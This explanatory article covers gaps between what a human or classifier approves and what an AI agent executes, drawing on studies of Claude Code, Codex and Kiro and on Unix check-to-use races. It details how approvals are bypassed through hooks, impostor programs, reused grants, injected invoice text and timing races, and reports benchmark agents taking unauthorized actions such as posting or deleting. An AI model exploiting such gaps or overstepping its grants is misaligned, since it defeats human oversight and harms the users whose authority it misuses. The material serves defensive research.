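# Gaps between what was approved and what an AI agent executes

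## How an AI agent asks for approval and then acts

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a language model choose and operate other software. It can search a mailbox, edit files, run commands or order a bank transfer. Some of these actions cost money or are hard to reverse, so many agents wait for permission before taking them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

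Approving an action and carrying it out are separate events. An approval screen, the software that runs the agent, a delay and often an outside service such as a bank come between them, so the executed action can differ from the approved one. Any material difference between the two is an approval-execution gap. The approver is the person or model that approves or rejects an action before the agent takes it. The effect is what the action changes in the world, including side effects.

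### One cycle, from proposal to effect

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the model then emits a call, the host program executes it, and the result goes back to the model, where it may influence the next step. A call is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, and it is only text until the host program runs it. People who build coding agents refer to the host program as the harness.

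*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes the approval cycle in four steps: the model proposes an action, the harness checks it, a human approves it, and the tool executes it.

The harness checks a call by comparing it with rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides, however specific the other rules are, so a rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud also blocks a listing command that a narrower rule allows. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness enforces these rules, not the model, so written instructions can change what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines its approval rules with a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the two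 as separate layers, and the agent has to ask mostly when a call would cross the sandbox boundary.

Giri and Raina (2026) found in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls during one week of interactive command-line sessions and made the rest without asking.

When the rules require an answer, the harness displays the tool call and waits. If the person refuses, the model may receive the reason and try another approach. If the person approves, the harness runs the tool. Wang argues that this last step is safe only if the harness executes the same action the person approved, an assumption developers rarely state. The four steps don't guarantee this by themselves, so someone has to build that guarantee in.

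### A 400-euro invoice

Suppose the office manager of a small design studio tells an agent to pay the 400-euro invoice from Lindner Paper, a supplier. The agent reads the invoice, which arrived as an email attachment. It opens the supplier's record in the accounting system, which contains the supplier's name and bank account, and checks past payments to see whether the studio has already paid. Then the model proposes a call to the payment tool, and the harness shows the manager the question "Pay €400.00 to Lindner Paper for invoice 2291?" with two buttons, Approve and Decline.

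| Part of the call | Value in the call | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Create bank transfer | "Pay" |
| Payee | Supplier record 118 | "Lindner Paper" |
| Amount and currency | 400.00 EUR | "€400.00" |
| Invoice | 2291 | "invoice 2291" |
| Account to pay from | The studio's main account | Nothing |
| Date | Today | Nothing |

Lindner's bank account number is in neither column. The payment service looks it up in record 118 when it makes the transfer. The service also marks the invoice as paid and emails the supplier a payment notice, but the screen shows neither action.

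### What a yes can cover

When a manager clicks Approve on a payment, the click seems to permit one exact call, with that payee and that amount, one time. Codex has a strict version of this kind of approval. When its automated reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for a single retry in the same context. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again.

Other approvals also cover future actions. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, it shows the command `npm test` and offers both a plain yes and "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so the saved rule allows more commands than the one shown, and it applies to later sessions in the same code repository. An "always allow payments to Lindner Paper" button would work the same way, covering next month's invoice for 4,000 euros before anyone has seen it.

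Either kind of recorded approval is a grant. Wang distinguishes the grant from the call because a person approves a standing rule before any specific call exists, so there is no single approved action to compare the later call with. One can only check whether the later call falls within the grant, and that depends on how the harness interprets the rule.

Users often give agents broad permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. The company reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed whole interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad in practice because a Python command can run any program. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users also allowed every command that begins with "python".

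Some approvals last for a whole session. In Claude Code, for example, permission to modify files can last until the session ends. With a similar rule for payments, one approval from the studio would cover every payment that afternoon.

Approving a written plan differs from approving a single action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source code until the user accepts it. When accepting, the user also chooses who will review the steps that follow. Anthropic's documentation lists one option that hands them to automated review and another that leaves each edit to the user. The user therefore approves a description in prose ("check the invoice against the order, pay Lindner, file the receipt"), while the calls that carry it out need separate approval. People appear to read plans more critically than permission prompts.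 Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though part of that difference may be that a plan gives people more to disagree with.

Users can also give approval in conversation. Claude Code's automated reviewer accepts such a statement if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is too vague to count as approval. Unless the user says otherwise, the permission covers one action. The reviewer rereads prohibitions from the transcript each time, so a prohibition can be lost when the software shortens a long transcript to save space.

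### Who gives the answer

The approver in all these cases may be a person or another model, and in 2026 the balance shifted towards the model.

Claude Code used to ask its user to approve every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published in March with the preview release of automated approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the company made the change because users approved 93% of the prompts, and so many clicks lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. On 7 August Anthropic announced that automated approval would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. By late November it was the built-in default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Scripted runs with no mode set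 still start in manual mode.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, except those broad enough to allow arbitrary code, and then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the working folder. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, touch unfamiliar systems or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. "Ask" rules still prompt the user, and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

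To support the switch, Anthropic had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers were working in a study environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own code, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The experiment measured how well an approver spots danger. It did not test whether the harness then runs what the approver saw, since the vendor changed only the text of the prompt and nothing dangerous could run.

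OpenAI keeps the user as the default approver in Codex. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, recommends the ask-first mode for most tasks, and users must turn on automatic review themselves. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes that option as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox stays the same and only the reviewer changes. Kiro added a similar option in November 2026. It approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when it is unsure. Giri and Raina report that Kiro's users had been approving 97.1% of requests.

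These automated approvers do not all receive the same material. When Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, it includes the user's messages and most of the agent's calls but removes what the tools returned, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot reach the classifier directly. The Codex reviewer receives a compact transcript that typically includes tool outputs, and it can run its own read-only checks. If the studio used an approver like Claude Code's, the approver would receive the manager's request and the proposed payment, but not the invoice or the supplier record. It would be harder to fool with a doctored invoice, but it could not detect that the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file.

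### Where the payment can part from the approval

Whoever answers, the studio's payment can come to differ from the approval in several ways:

- The screen shows the agent's own summary, "€400 to Lindner Paper", while the call names another supplier.
- The manager once clicked "always allow", and the agent uses that grant for a much larger invoice.
- Another program changes the amount in the call after the manager has pressed Approve.
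- Someone edits the bank account in record 118 between the approval and the transfer, which is a check-to-use race.
- The manager approved a plan that began with checking the order, and the agent pays without checking.
- Text hidden in the invoice leads the agent to use the studio's authority for a stranger, as a confused deputy.
- The payment service responds too slowly, the agent tries again, and Lindner receives €800.
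- The manager approves on Monday and cancels the order on Wednesday, and the agent pays on Friday.
- The transfer is correct, but the service also emails Lindner a list of the studio's other unpaid bills.

### Some terms from cryptography

Several of the remedies for these failures use cryptography. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The same data always gives the same digest, and changing an amount from 400.00 to 4000.00 gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share a digest. Kodathala and colleagues use SHA-256, which produces 256-bit digests. A harness can store the digest of the call it displayed, compute the digest again just before execution, and block the call if the two differ. However, a digest is not evidence that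 anyone approved the call, because anyone who has the call can compute it.

A digital signature supplies that evidence. The signer holds a private key and shares a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature over a given piece of data, and anyone with the public key can verify it. In the design that Kodathala and colleagues built, the private key is a passkey on the user's phone, and the phone signs a value that commits to the digest of the call. An auditor could later confirm that this phone signed for this payment. The signature does not prove that the manager read the screen first, since the phone's authenticator does not itself display what it signs.

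A message authentication code does a similar job with one secret key that both sides share. One side computes a short code from the message and the key, and the other side repeats the computation and compares the results. The common type, HMAC, computes the code with a hash function. Anyone who can check a code can also make one, so the code cannot prove to an outsider which side approved the payment. An agent that could read the key could forge approvals. Wang's prototype uses a keyed code over seven fields, including the person, the session, the tool, the arguments and an expiry time, and the process that issues the code does not give the agent the key during the approval exchange.

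A copied signature or code works as well as the original. To prevent reuse, the approver's software includes a nonce in the approval, which is a value meant for one use only. The checking side remembers the nonces it has accepted and rejects any that appear again, so a retry cannot use the same approval twice. The approval can also have an expiry, a time after which the checking side refuses it. With an expiry of ten minutes, the agent could not have used Monday's approval to pay the invoice on Friday, but the approval would still have been valid if someone had edited record 118 in the fifth minute.

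## When an executed action counts as the approved one

A good test for a gap compares the call with the grant, and then compares the effects with what the grant permits. This is better than asking whether the harness ran the same action that a person approved. Wang abandons that simpler test because it cannot handle standing rules. It also fails for one-off payments, because two identical calls to pay supplier record 118 can send €400 to two different accounts if someone edits the record in between.

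### Wang's condition

Wang's definition needs six terms. In slightly simplified notation, the Lindner payment fills them in like this:

| Term | Meaning | In the invoice payment |
|---|---|---|
| G | The grant: who gave it, to which agent, in which session, for which tool and within what scope | The manager's approval, for this agent in this afternoon's session, of a €400.00 bank transfer to record 118 for invoice 2291 |
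| c | The call: which agent makes it, in which session, with which tool and arguments | The agent's request to create that transfer |
| s | The state of the surroundings when the call runs | The account number in record 118, the payment service's settings |
| D(G, c) | Whether the call falls within the grant | True if the agent, session, tool and arguments all match |
| E(c, s) | Everything the call does in that state | €400 goes to the stored account, the invoice now counts as paid, Lindner gets an email |
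| P(G, c) | The effects that the grant permits for this call | A €400 payment to Lindner's own account and the usual bookkeeping |

There is a gap if the harness runs c without asking again and at least one of these is true:

- D(G, c) is false, so the call falls outside the grant.
- E(c, s) includes something outside P(G, c), so the call has an effect that the grant does not permit.

A transfer of €4,000 falls outside the studio's grant because the amount differs. A €400 transfer by a helper agent also falls outside it, because the grant names a different agent. Software that compares the call's fields with the grant can detect both. But if someone has edited the account number in record 118, the money goes to a stranger, and the software cannot detect this because every field of the call still matches the grant.

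The condition rules out only effects outside P(G, c). If the bank rejects the transfer and nothing happens, there is no such effect and so no gap. An agent that pays Lindner but skips the order check in the approved plan also passes, as long as each call it makes falls within its grant. Yet the manager agreed to a payment that follows a check, so skipping the check is a material difference by any ordinary standard.

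The grant also has no field for the number of uses. If the agent repeats the transfer in the same session, both calls match the grant unless its scope includes the word "once".

### What a grant permits

Most of the difficulty is in defining P(G, c). Claude Code's settings do not fully define what a permission rule covers, so Wang wrote a policy before measuring anything against it. An exact grant covers a call only if the call's text is identical to the approved text, and a wildcard grant covers a call only if it begins with the approved words. The call must also come from the same agent and session as the grant, unless the user has explicitly extended the grant to others. The permitted effects are those named in the approved text or produced directly by running it.

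If a ban on unnamed effects were applied literally, almost any action would count as a gap. A bank transfer changes a balance, adds lines to several logs and may incur a fee, and no approval screen lists all of that. Wang avoids this problem with a narrow policy. In each experiment, it forbids a program from reaching one file or other resource, chosen in advance, through a mechanism that the approved text never names. A test program may still read its ordinary test files.

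### An approved commit that saves an unapproved file

Wang's most instructive case involves Git, the program most software developers use to keep a history of their code. A developer stages changes, marking them for inclusion, and then runs a commit, which saves the staged changes as one entry in the history. A project can also contain hooks, which are scripts Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as just before each commit.

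In the experiment, the settings allow one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves the staged changes with the message "wip". The project has a source file and a file of scratch notes with an unstaged edit. A hook stages every changed file before each commit, which Wang describes as a common convention. The agent receives an ordinary coding task, and when it runs the approved command, the hook stages the notes and Git saves them along with the code.

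The call matches the grant letter for letter, so D(G, c) is true. The hook is part of the state s. The effects include saving the notes, which the approved text doesn't mention.

This happened in 9 of 20 runs. In eight of them, the agent used the approved text unchanged. In the ninth, it added a harmless status command at the end. Claude Code allowed the call, although Wang's stricter policy puts it outside the grant. In ten other runs, the agent tried to commit the source file alone, and Claude Code blocked the command because its text differed from the approved one. In the remaining run, the agent never tried to commit.

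So every commit that went through included the notes. The hook worked each time, and the 45% rate reflects how often the agent typed the approved words. The harness ran the command that saved more than anyone had approved, although it rejected others that would have saved less.

Whether this is a gap depends on the approver. Wang concedes that a developer might well want all changed files in the commit. Someone who installed the hook could reasonably understand "commit" to mean "stage everything and commit", but someone who recently downloaded the project may not know the hook exists. Wang's policy does not assume that the approver has read the project's configuration. This seems safer for an approval screen, since people can judge only what they see or already know, but it will produce some false alarms for people who know their projects well.

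### Six classes and how often they occurred

Wang sorts these failures into six classes according to which part of the approval failed. Wang tested all six on one version of Claude Code with one model. For each test, Wang wrote a permission rule into the settings, gave the agent a harmless task and planted a marker that only an action beyond the grant would touch. A logger recorded every call just before it ran. The tests involved no attacker, and the tasks contained no hostile text.

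| Class | What the settings allowed | What went beyond it | Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any command beginning `npm run test` | The test script read a file that the rule does not name | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Argument | One exact commit command | A hook added the notes file | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
| Session | A standing rule, treated as coming from an earlier session | The agent used it in a new session | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
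| Tool, same name | Commands beginning `cat`, which displays a file | A different program named `cat` ran and wrote to a file | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Tool, other tool | The web-fetching tool, for one site | The agent tried to reach another address from the command line | 0 of 19 | 0–17% |
| Delegation | One exact script, for the main agent | A subagent ran it | 18 of 19 | 75–99% |
| Description | Reading files | The description of a command left out the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

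The 20-out-of-20 results show that these gaps exist more than they measure how often they occur. Claude Code's standing rules do not record the session in which a user created them, so the harness cannot tell whether a rule came from the current one, and the outcome is the same every time. The outcome is also fixed for the planted `cat` program. A computer finds a program by searching a list of folders in order for its name, and Wang put an impostor in the first folder, which the harness cannot detect because it checks only the name. In one of these runs, the model declined to use `cat` to change a file, writing that this would be a backdoor around its permission, but the impostor had already changed the file.

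In the blocked test, Claude Code refused every attempt to reach the network from the command line because the only permission covered a different tool. The harness therefore enforces the choice of tool but does not check which program a command name runs.

The delegation and session results are weaker evidence of a problem than their rates suggest. In the delegation test, the task told the main agent to have a subagent (a second agent it starts for part of a job) run the approved script, so the user got what they had asked for. Someone who chose Claude Code's "don't ask again" option would probably not be surprised that it still applied in a later session. Both cases count as gaps only because Wang's policy ties each approval to one agent and one session. Wang calls this a stipulation and accepts that a user could approve future sessions or subagents in advance.

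The test-script and hook cases don't depend on that stipulation, and they are harder to prevent because every field of the call matches the grant. A check on those fields, such as Wang's keyed code, can stop a subagent from using another agent's approval, but it can't determine what a hook will do.

In the description test, each command came with a short description for the approval screen, and Wang's software checked whether the description named the file that the command touched. Nobody read the descriptions, so the result of 2 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often people would be misled. A description can name the right file and still give a false idea of what the command will do to it.

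### How far the rates carry

Wang built these environments to contain the fault, so the figures show that the harness runs such calls without asking again, but not how many real projects have a hook or test script of this kind. No person clicked Approve in any run either, because Wang had already written the rules into the settings, as if an earlier session had left them there.

The runs were also less independent than the intervals assume. In all 138 valid runs, Claude Code loaded extra plugins and a summary of a previous session, which may have influenced what the agent did. Wang scored the runs with software and checked a sample by hand while able to see the software's scores. The check found that the software had scored four of the test-script runs as blocked because of an unrelated refusal. Correcting this raised the count from 16 to 20.

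Wang tried to repeat the study on Codex. In the scripted mode of the version tested, Codex never called Wang's logger for shell commands or file writes, and its output contained no approval events. The rates therefore apply to one coding agent and might differ for a harness that matches its rules differently.

### Two definitions based on intent

Wang compares execution with a stated reading of the approved text, not with what the approver privately meant. In *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead define the gap as the difference between what a person intends to authorize and what the agent finally does. They trace it to three sources: instructions are incomplete, material the agent reads along the way redirects it, and limits are lost when one agent hands work to another.

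In one example, Alice asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. One agent picks an 8 a.m. departure, and another picks an economy ticket listed at $235. A booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, and checks only that a seat is available and the payment goes through. Alice pays $263, although every step passed its own check.

The example also shows the weakness of their standard. Wu and colleagues point out that Alice's instruction leaves open whether $250 means the listed fare or the final charge, and then treat the $263 as a violation of what she intended. It may be, but nothing she wrote establishes that. They accept that an agent cannot observe intent, so some of their proposed checks compare each step with the agent's interpretation of the request. If the agent misunderstood Alice at the start, those checks would pass the wrong booking.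 An earlier check is meant to identify open questions before the agent starts planning, but it would help only where the software detected them.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, also start from intent, but they count only departures that an attack causes. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's source code into instructions for the machine. A compiler is correct if the result behaves as the source code prescribes, and researchers have proved this for a realistic compiler called CompCert. Qu and colleagues want a similar guarantee for agents and divide it into four properties:

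- Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Sensitive data goes only to destinations with permission to receive it.
- Tools do only what their documentation declares.
- Text that is irrelevant to the task does not change the agent's decision.

They give the last property a formula, J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read, δ is an irrelevant addition to that material, and J is the agent's decision. Suppose someone adds a line to the invoice that calls Lindner the studio's most trusted supplier. The property fails if the agent proposes payment after reading that line but would otherwise have asked about a missing order number. It fails even if the manager then approves the payment and the harness executes the payment exactly as shown.

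None of the eleven defences that Qu and colleagues reviewed provides all four properties. The comparison with compilers also has an important limit. CompCert's proof relies on a formal definition of C against which to compare the compiler's output, and an instruction like "Pay the invoice if it's in order" has no such definition.

The three definitions give different answers in ordinary cases:

| Case | Wang | Wu and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
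|---|---|---|---|
| A hook adds the notes to an approved commit | Gap | Gap if the developer did not want the notes saved | No violation, since nobody attacked |
| A subagent runs an approved script at the user's request | Gap | No gap | No violation |
| "Allow payments to Lindner this afternoon" pays a genuine €4,000 invoice | No gap | Gap if the manager had only small bills in mind | No violation |
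| Praise in the invoice sways the agent, and the manager approves the payment | No gap | Gap if the manager wanted only checked invoices paid | Violation |

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey, contrasts fixed permissions with an agent's changing trustworthiness. This raises the broader question of whether an agent should hold a permission at all, not whether the harness ran what someone approved.

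### Intent or recorded text

Intent is probably closer to what people care about. The manager wants the right supplier to receive the right amount, and doesn't care whether a string matches a pattern. But the harness can't access the manager's intention, and on many points the manager had none. For example, the manager probably never considered which of the studio's accounts the money should come from. Someone who has to explain a payment afterwards may also remember an intention that suits the outcome.

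Recorded text avoids those problems because the harness can check it before acting and an auditor can check it later. It still needs interpretation, and Wang had to decide separately for each experiment what the approved words permitted. Both standards rely on someone's judgment of what the words cover, but recorded text lets people make that judgment before the agent acts.

The same can be done, up to a point, for a user's instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which each task has a contract containing the user's instruction, criteria for finishing the job and a list of actions outside the authorization. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but posting under the user's name is on the list. The researchers expanded 44 documented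 cases in which an agent had gone too far into 286 tasks, and ran each task with 24 combinations of harness, model and reasoning effort. Agents performed a listed action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs.

The benchmark deliberately left those actions technically possible, so it measures what agents do when nothing stops them and doesn't test an approval screen. It does offer a way to turn a vague boundary into something two people can check. However, a contract contains only the oversteps its writers thought of, so the benchmark doesn't count any others.

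Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that whether an action is harmful is separate from whether it is authorized. In matched tasks, agents went beyond their instructions in 17.9% of runs where the action did direct harm and 20.8% where it did not. A definition that required damage would exclude an agent that deletes only junk mail when its owner had asked for suggestions, even though the owner did not approve the deletion.

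Comparing calls with the recorded text can miss violations when the harness checks one call at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes actions that are each permissible but together produce a result the user had forbidden. Suppose the manager has told the agent never to let suppliers see what the studio owes to others. One rule permits the agent to export the list of unpaid bills, and another permits it to email files to Lindner. Using both permissions to send Lindner the list would break the manager's instruction. The remedy is to include the prohibition in the record and compare the calls' combined result with it, which still doesn't require anyone to guess what the manager meant.

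Recorded text is therefore the better standard for deciding whether the harness ran what someone approved, as long as the text includes the user's prohibitions and someone has fixed in advance how to read it. Intent is the right standard for deciding whether the grant was a good one. If the manager allows all payments to Lindner for the afternoon and the agent pays a genuine bill for €4,000, the mistake is in the grant, and comparing the call with the grant won't reveal it.

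### The argument that approval gives control

People who rely on approval usually take for granted an argument with five premises:

1. The approver judged what the screen showed.
2. What the screen showed matches the recorded approval.
3. The recorded approval matches the call that the harness runs.
4. The grounds for the approval still hold when the call takes effect.
5. The call has only the effects that the approver foresaw.

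If all five premises are true, the approver considered and accepted the action that was executed. This control is limited because the manager can stop a payment, but the agent decides which payments to propose and which not to mention. If any premise is false, even that limited control fails.

The argument fits best when the approver approved a single exact call. Under a standing rule, the approver judged only a pattern and never saw the call itself. The executed action then needs to fall within that pattern rather than match an exact call, and the approver could have foreseen its effects only in general terms.

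The weakest premise in practice may be that the approver judged the screen at all. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through, and a perfect match between screen and execution would not have stopped those. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, openly leaves this problem aside. Weng defines a property called consent integrity, which has four conditions:

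- Trusted software generates the screen from the real action and ignores the agent's description of it.
- The screen shows every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or what the action will destroy.
- The agent can neither alter the screen nor answer it.
- No other action can run under the approval.

These conditions would ensure that the screen, the record and the call match. Weng leaves to future research whether people understand what the screen shows.

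Foreseeing the effects is harder because the record may not contain the necessary information. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, a separate paper from Wang's despite the title, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared 111 approval records with what ran. They sorted effects into six broad types, such as writing files or using the network. In 40 cases, the record left out at least one type of effect that occurred. Their standard is looser than Wang's in one respect, because a record that lists file changes covers a change to any file, including the scratch notes.

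They also prove that no rule can make up for the missing information. Two payments to Lindner could have identical records, even though the service sends an ordinary payment notice with one and attaches a list of the studio's unpaid bills to the other. The studio would allow the first and stop the second, but an approver who sees only the record cannot tell them apart. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an approver who allows such payments with probability p is right about the harmless one with probability p and about the harmful one with probability 1 − p, and both cannot equal 1. The approver must either get more information beforehand or treat every such payment as if it were the harmful one.

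In Wang's commit case, the hook was already in the project when the commit was approved, so an up-to-date approval would have failed in the same way. The premise about grounds instead covers cases where the approver could have foreseen every effect at the time, but the facts then changed. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. The same approved call can have a different effect because a name now points to something else or a repeated search returns different results. If the manager approves an email to "all suppliers with open orders" on Monday and the agent sends it on Friday, the recipients may include companies that had no open orders when the manager approved it.

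## The race between checking and acting

Programmers dealt with stale approvals decades before AI agents existed. A program checks that a condition holds, then acts on that result after the condition has changed. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, or a check-to-use race. The early work on Unix files is still useful because researchers tried the obvious repairs first, and one that looked promising failed badly.

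### A file name that comes to point elsewhere

On Unix, a program normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, but a few programs need more. The program that changes passwords has to write to a file that ordinary users may not change, so it runs with the permissions of the administrator, who can open every file on the machine. If a privileged program also saves data to a file that the user names, it must first check that the user has permission to write to that file. Unix has had a call for this purpose, `access`, since 1979. Programmers wrote programs that called `access` on the file and then opened it if the check passed.

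*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) explains why this is unsafe. Suppose the user gives the program the name of their own file, `/tmp/X`, and `access` confirms that they may write to it. Before the program opens the file, the user deletes it and attaches the same name to the system's password file. The program then opens `/tmp/X` and writes to the password file. Both calls worked correctly, but the program wrote to a different file from the one `access` had checked. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw.

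The fault arises because Unix follows the path in a file name again each time a program uses the name. According to Bishop and Dilger, an attacker can exploit this only if one step in the program relies on an earlier one and the attacker can change what the name refers to between the two steps. The same code is harmless if the attacker cannot alter any directory along the path.

The studio's payment meets the first condition because the service reads record 118 only after the approval. Whether it meets the second depends on who can edit supplier records.

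A Unix program can also refer to a file more directly, by its file descriptor, a number the system returns when the program opens the file. The descriptor keeps referring to that file whatever happens to its name, so two steps that both use the descriptor cannot reach different files. This protects only against a switch of files. Bishop and Dilger point out that if the program reads the file, an attacker can still change its contents.

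They also showed that no general procedure can find every such flaw in every program. Their prototype scanner reported 24 suspicious intervals in sendmail, a mail server, and a manual check confirmed five as real flaws. One of them let a user loosen the permissions on a protected file. The next version of sendmail fixed that flaw on systems with a call that changes permissions through a file descriptor.

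### Why checking again does not help

It is tempting to repair the fault by checking more than once, for example by confirming after the file is open that the name still leads to it. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no arrangement of such checks is safe under three assumptions:

- The program can test the user's permission only through the file's name, not through its descriptor.
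- No single call both tests permission and returns a fixed reference to the file.
- The attacker can win every race, which means making a change between any two calls.

In the proof, the attacker puts a harmless file under the name just before each permission check and replaces it with the protected file just after. Every permission check therefore applies to the harmless file and passes. All the program's other calls reach the protected file, so their results agree with one another and give the program no sign of the swap.

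Dean and Hu note that the argument applies beyond files. If a harness checks that record 118 in the accounting system still holds Lindner's account and then sends the payment as a separate request, checking ten times is no safer than checking once against an attacker with good enough timing.

Dean and Hu measured how often their attack won the race. Per million attempts, it succeeded 14 times on a single-processor machine, 1,316 times on a workstation from the early 1990s, and 117,573 times, or almost 12%, on a machine with two processors. They therefore proposed repeating the check and the opening *k* more times, and confirming each time that the program had opened the same file. The attacker would then have to win 2*k* + 1 races in a row. If the chance of winning each race is *p*, the chance of winning them all is about *p*^(2*k*+1). With seven extra rounds and a 10% chance per race, that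 is one in a quadrillion.

A year later, in a reply with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated this defence in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. They slowed the victim program's file lookups, which made each window longer, and detected from outside when each call had begun. An attacker who can do both wins nearly every race, and even a 99% chance per race gives an 86% chance of winning fifteen in a row.

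Even with a hundred rounds, the defence failed in most trials. Borisov and colleagues then tested a version that randomly mixed checks and openings, and broke it in 19% to 88% of trials, depending on the system. The formula was correct, but Dean and Hu had used the wrong value of *p* because they had measured *p* with an attacker who could not control the victim's timing.

### Two remedies that hold

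One remedy is to refer to the object itself rather than to a name that someone can redirect. The other is to make the check and the use one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation, so that nothing can change in between.

Borisov and colleagues recommend a method that uses both. The privileged program starts a helper that has only the user's permissions. The helper opens the file, and the operating system checks permission as part of opening it. The helper then passes the descriptor back to the privileged program. On their Linux machine this took 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the unsafe pair of calls. Because the helper has no extra authority to misuse, the method also avoids the confused-deputy problem that led to the creation of `access`.

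In the studio, the first remedy would put Lindner's actual account number in the approved call instead of "record 118". With the second, the payment service would compare the record with the approved version and make the transfer in one database transaction, during which nobody else could edit the record.

Which remedy works depends on the fact. The system can put an account number in the call, where it stays the same. But it has to check facts such as whether the manager has since cancelled the order at the moment of payment, because they are kept in another record and may change for good reasons.

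### Races between an agent's tool calls

An agent takes longer than an ordinary program to move from a check to an action, because the model must read the result of one call before it writes the next. Few researchers have studied the consequences. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers on how agents execute actions and counted only two about check-to-use races.

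*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the earlier of the two, started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, chat and office software. Removing the tasks about hostile instructions and those with fewer than two tool calls left 66. Lilienthal and Hong then read the correct sequence of calls for each task. In 56 of the 66, an early call read something that a later call assumed had not changed.

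That figure measures how often a race is possible, not how often anything goes wrong. An agent that reads a calendar and then books a meeting counts as having a possible race, even if nobody else uses the calendar. In Bishop and Dilger's terms, the researchers counted the interval but did not determine whether anyone could exploit it.

They tried three defences:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
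|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Plans with a possible race fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | A model labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and software stops the agent when it is about to use such a pair | Found 25% of the races in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans |
| Tool fusing | One combined tool replaces a risky pair | The average gap between the two calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

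With all three in place, the gap between calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from roughly eight runs to five, which is too small a change to show much.

The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the hand count, which found a possible race in 55 of the 66 plans. The final test may have counted only the runs that the monitor flagged. The monitor caught 14% of races in the agent's plans, and 14% of 55 is about eight runs, or 12% of 66. If the test did count only flagged runs, it missed most of the vulnerable ones both before and after. The monitor was weak because it saw only the descriptions of the tools, while the people labelling the tasks also knew what the user wanted.

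Fusing tools had the largest effect, but it saves time by removing the model's chance to read the first result before the second call runs. That is fine if a fixed rule can decide what happens next, such as "pay only if the balance covers it". If the model has to judge whether the invoice matches the order, or the manager has to approve the payment, that step must happen between the two calls, so they cannot be fused. A fused tool is also atomic only if the service itself prevents other changes while the tool runs; otherwise, fusing only shortens the window between the check and the action.

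### Web pages that change while the agent plans

The other study, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looks at agents that operate a web browser. It gives the example of the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads shortly after the rest. If the agent has already decided to click on an article, the click can land on the advertisement. A person would notice the change and wait, but the agent is working from an earlier view of the page.

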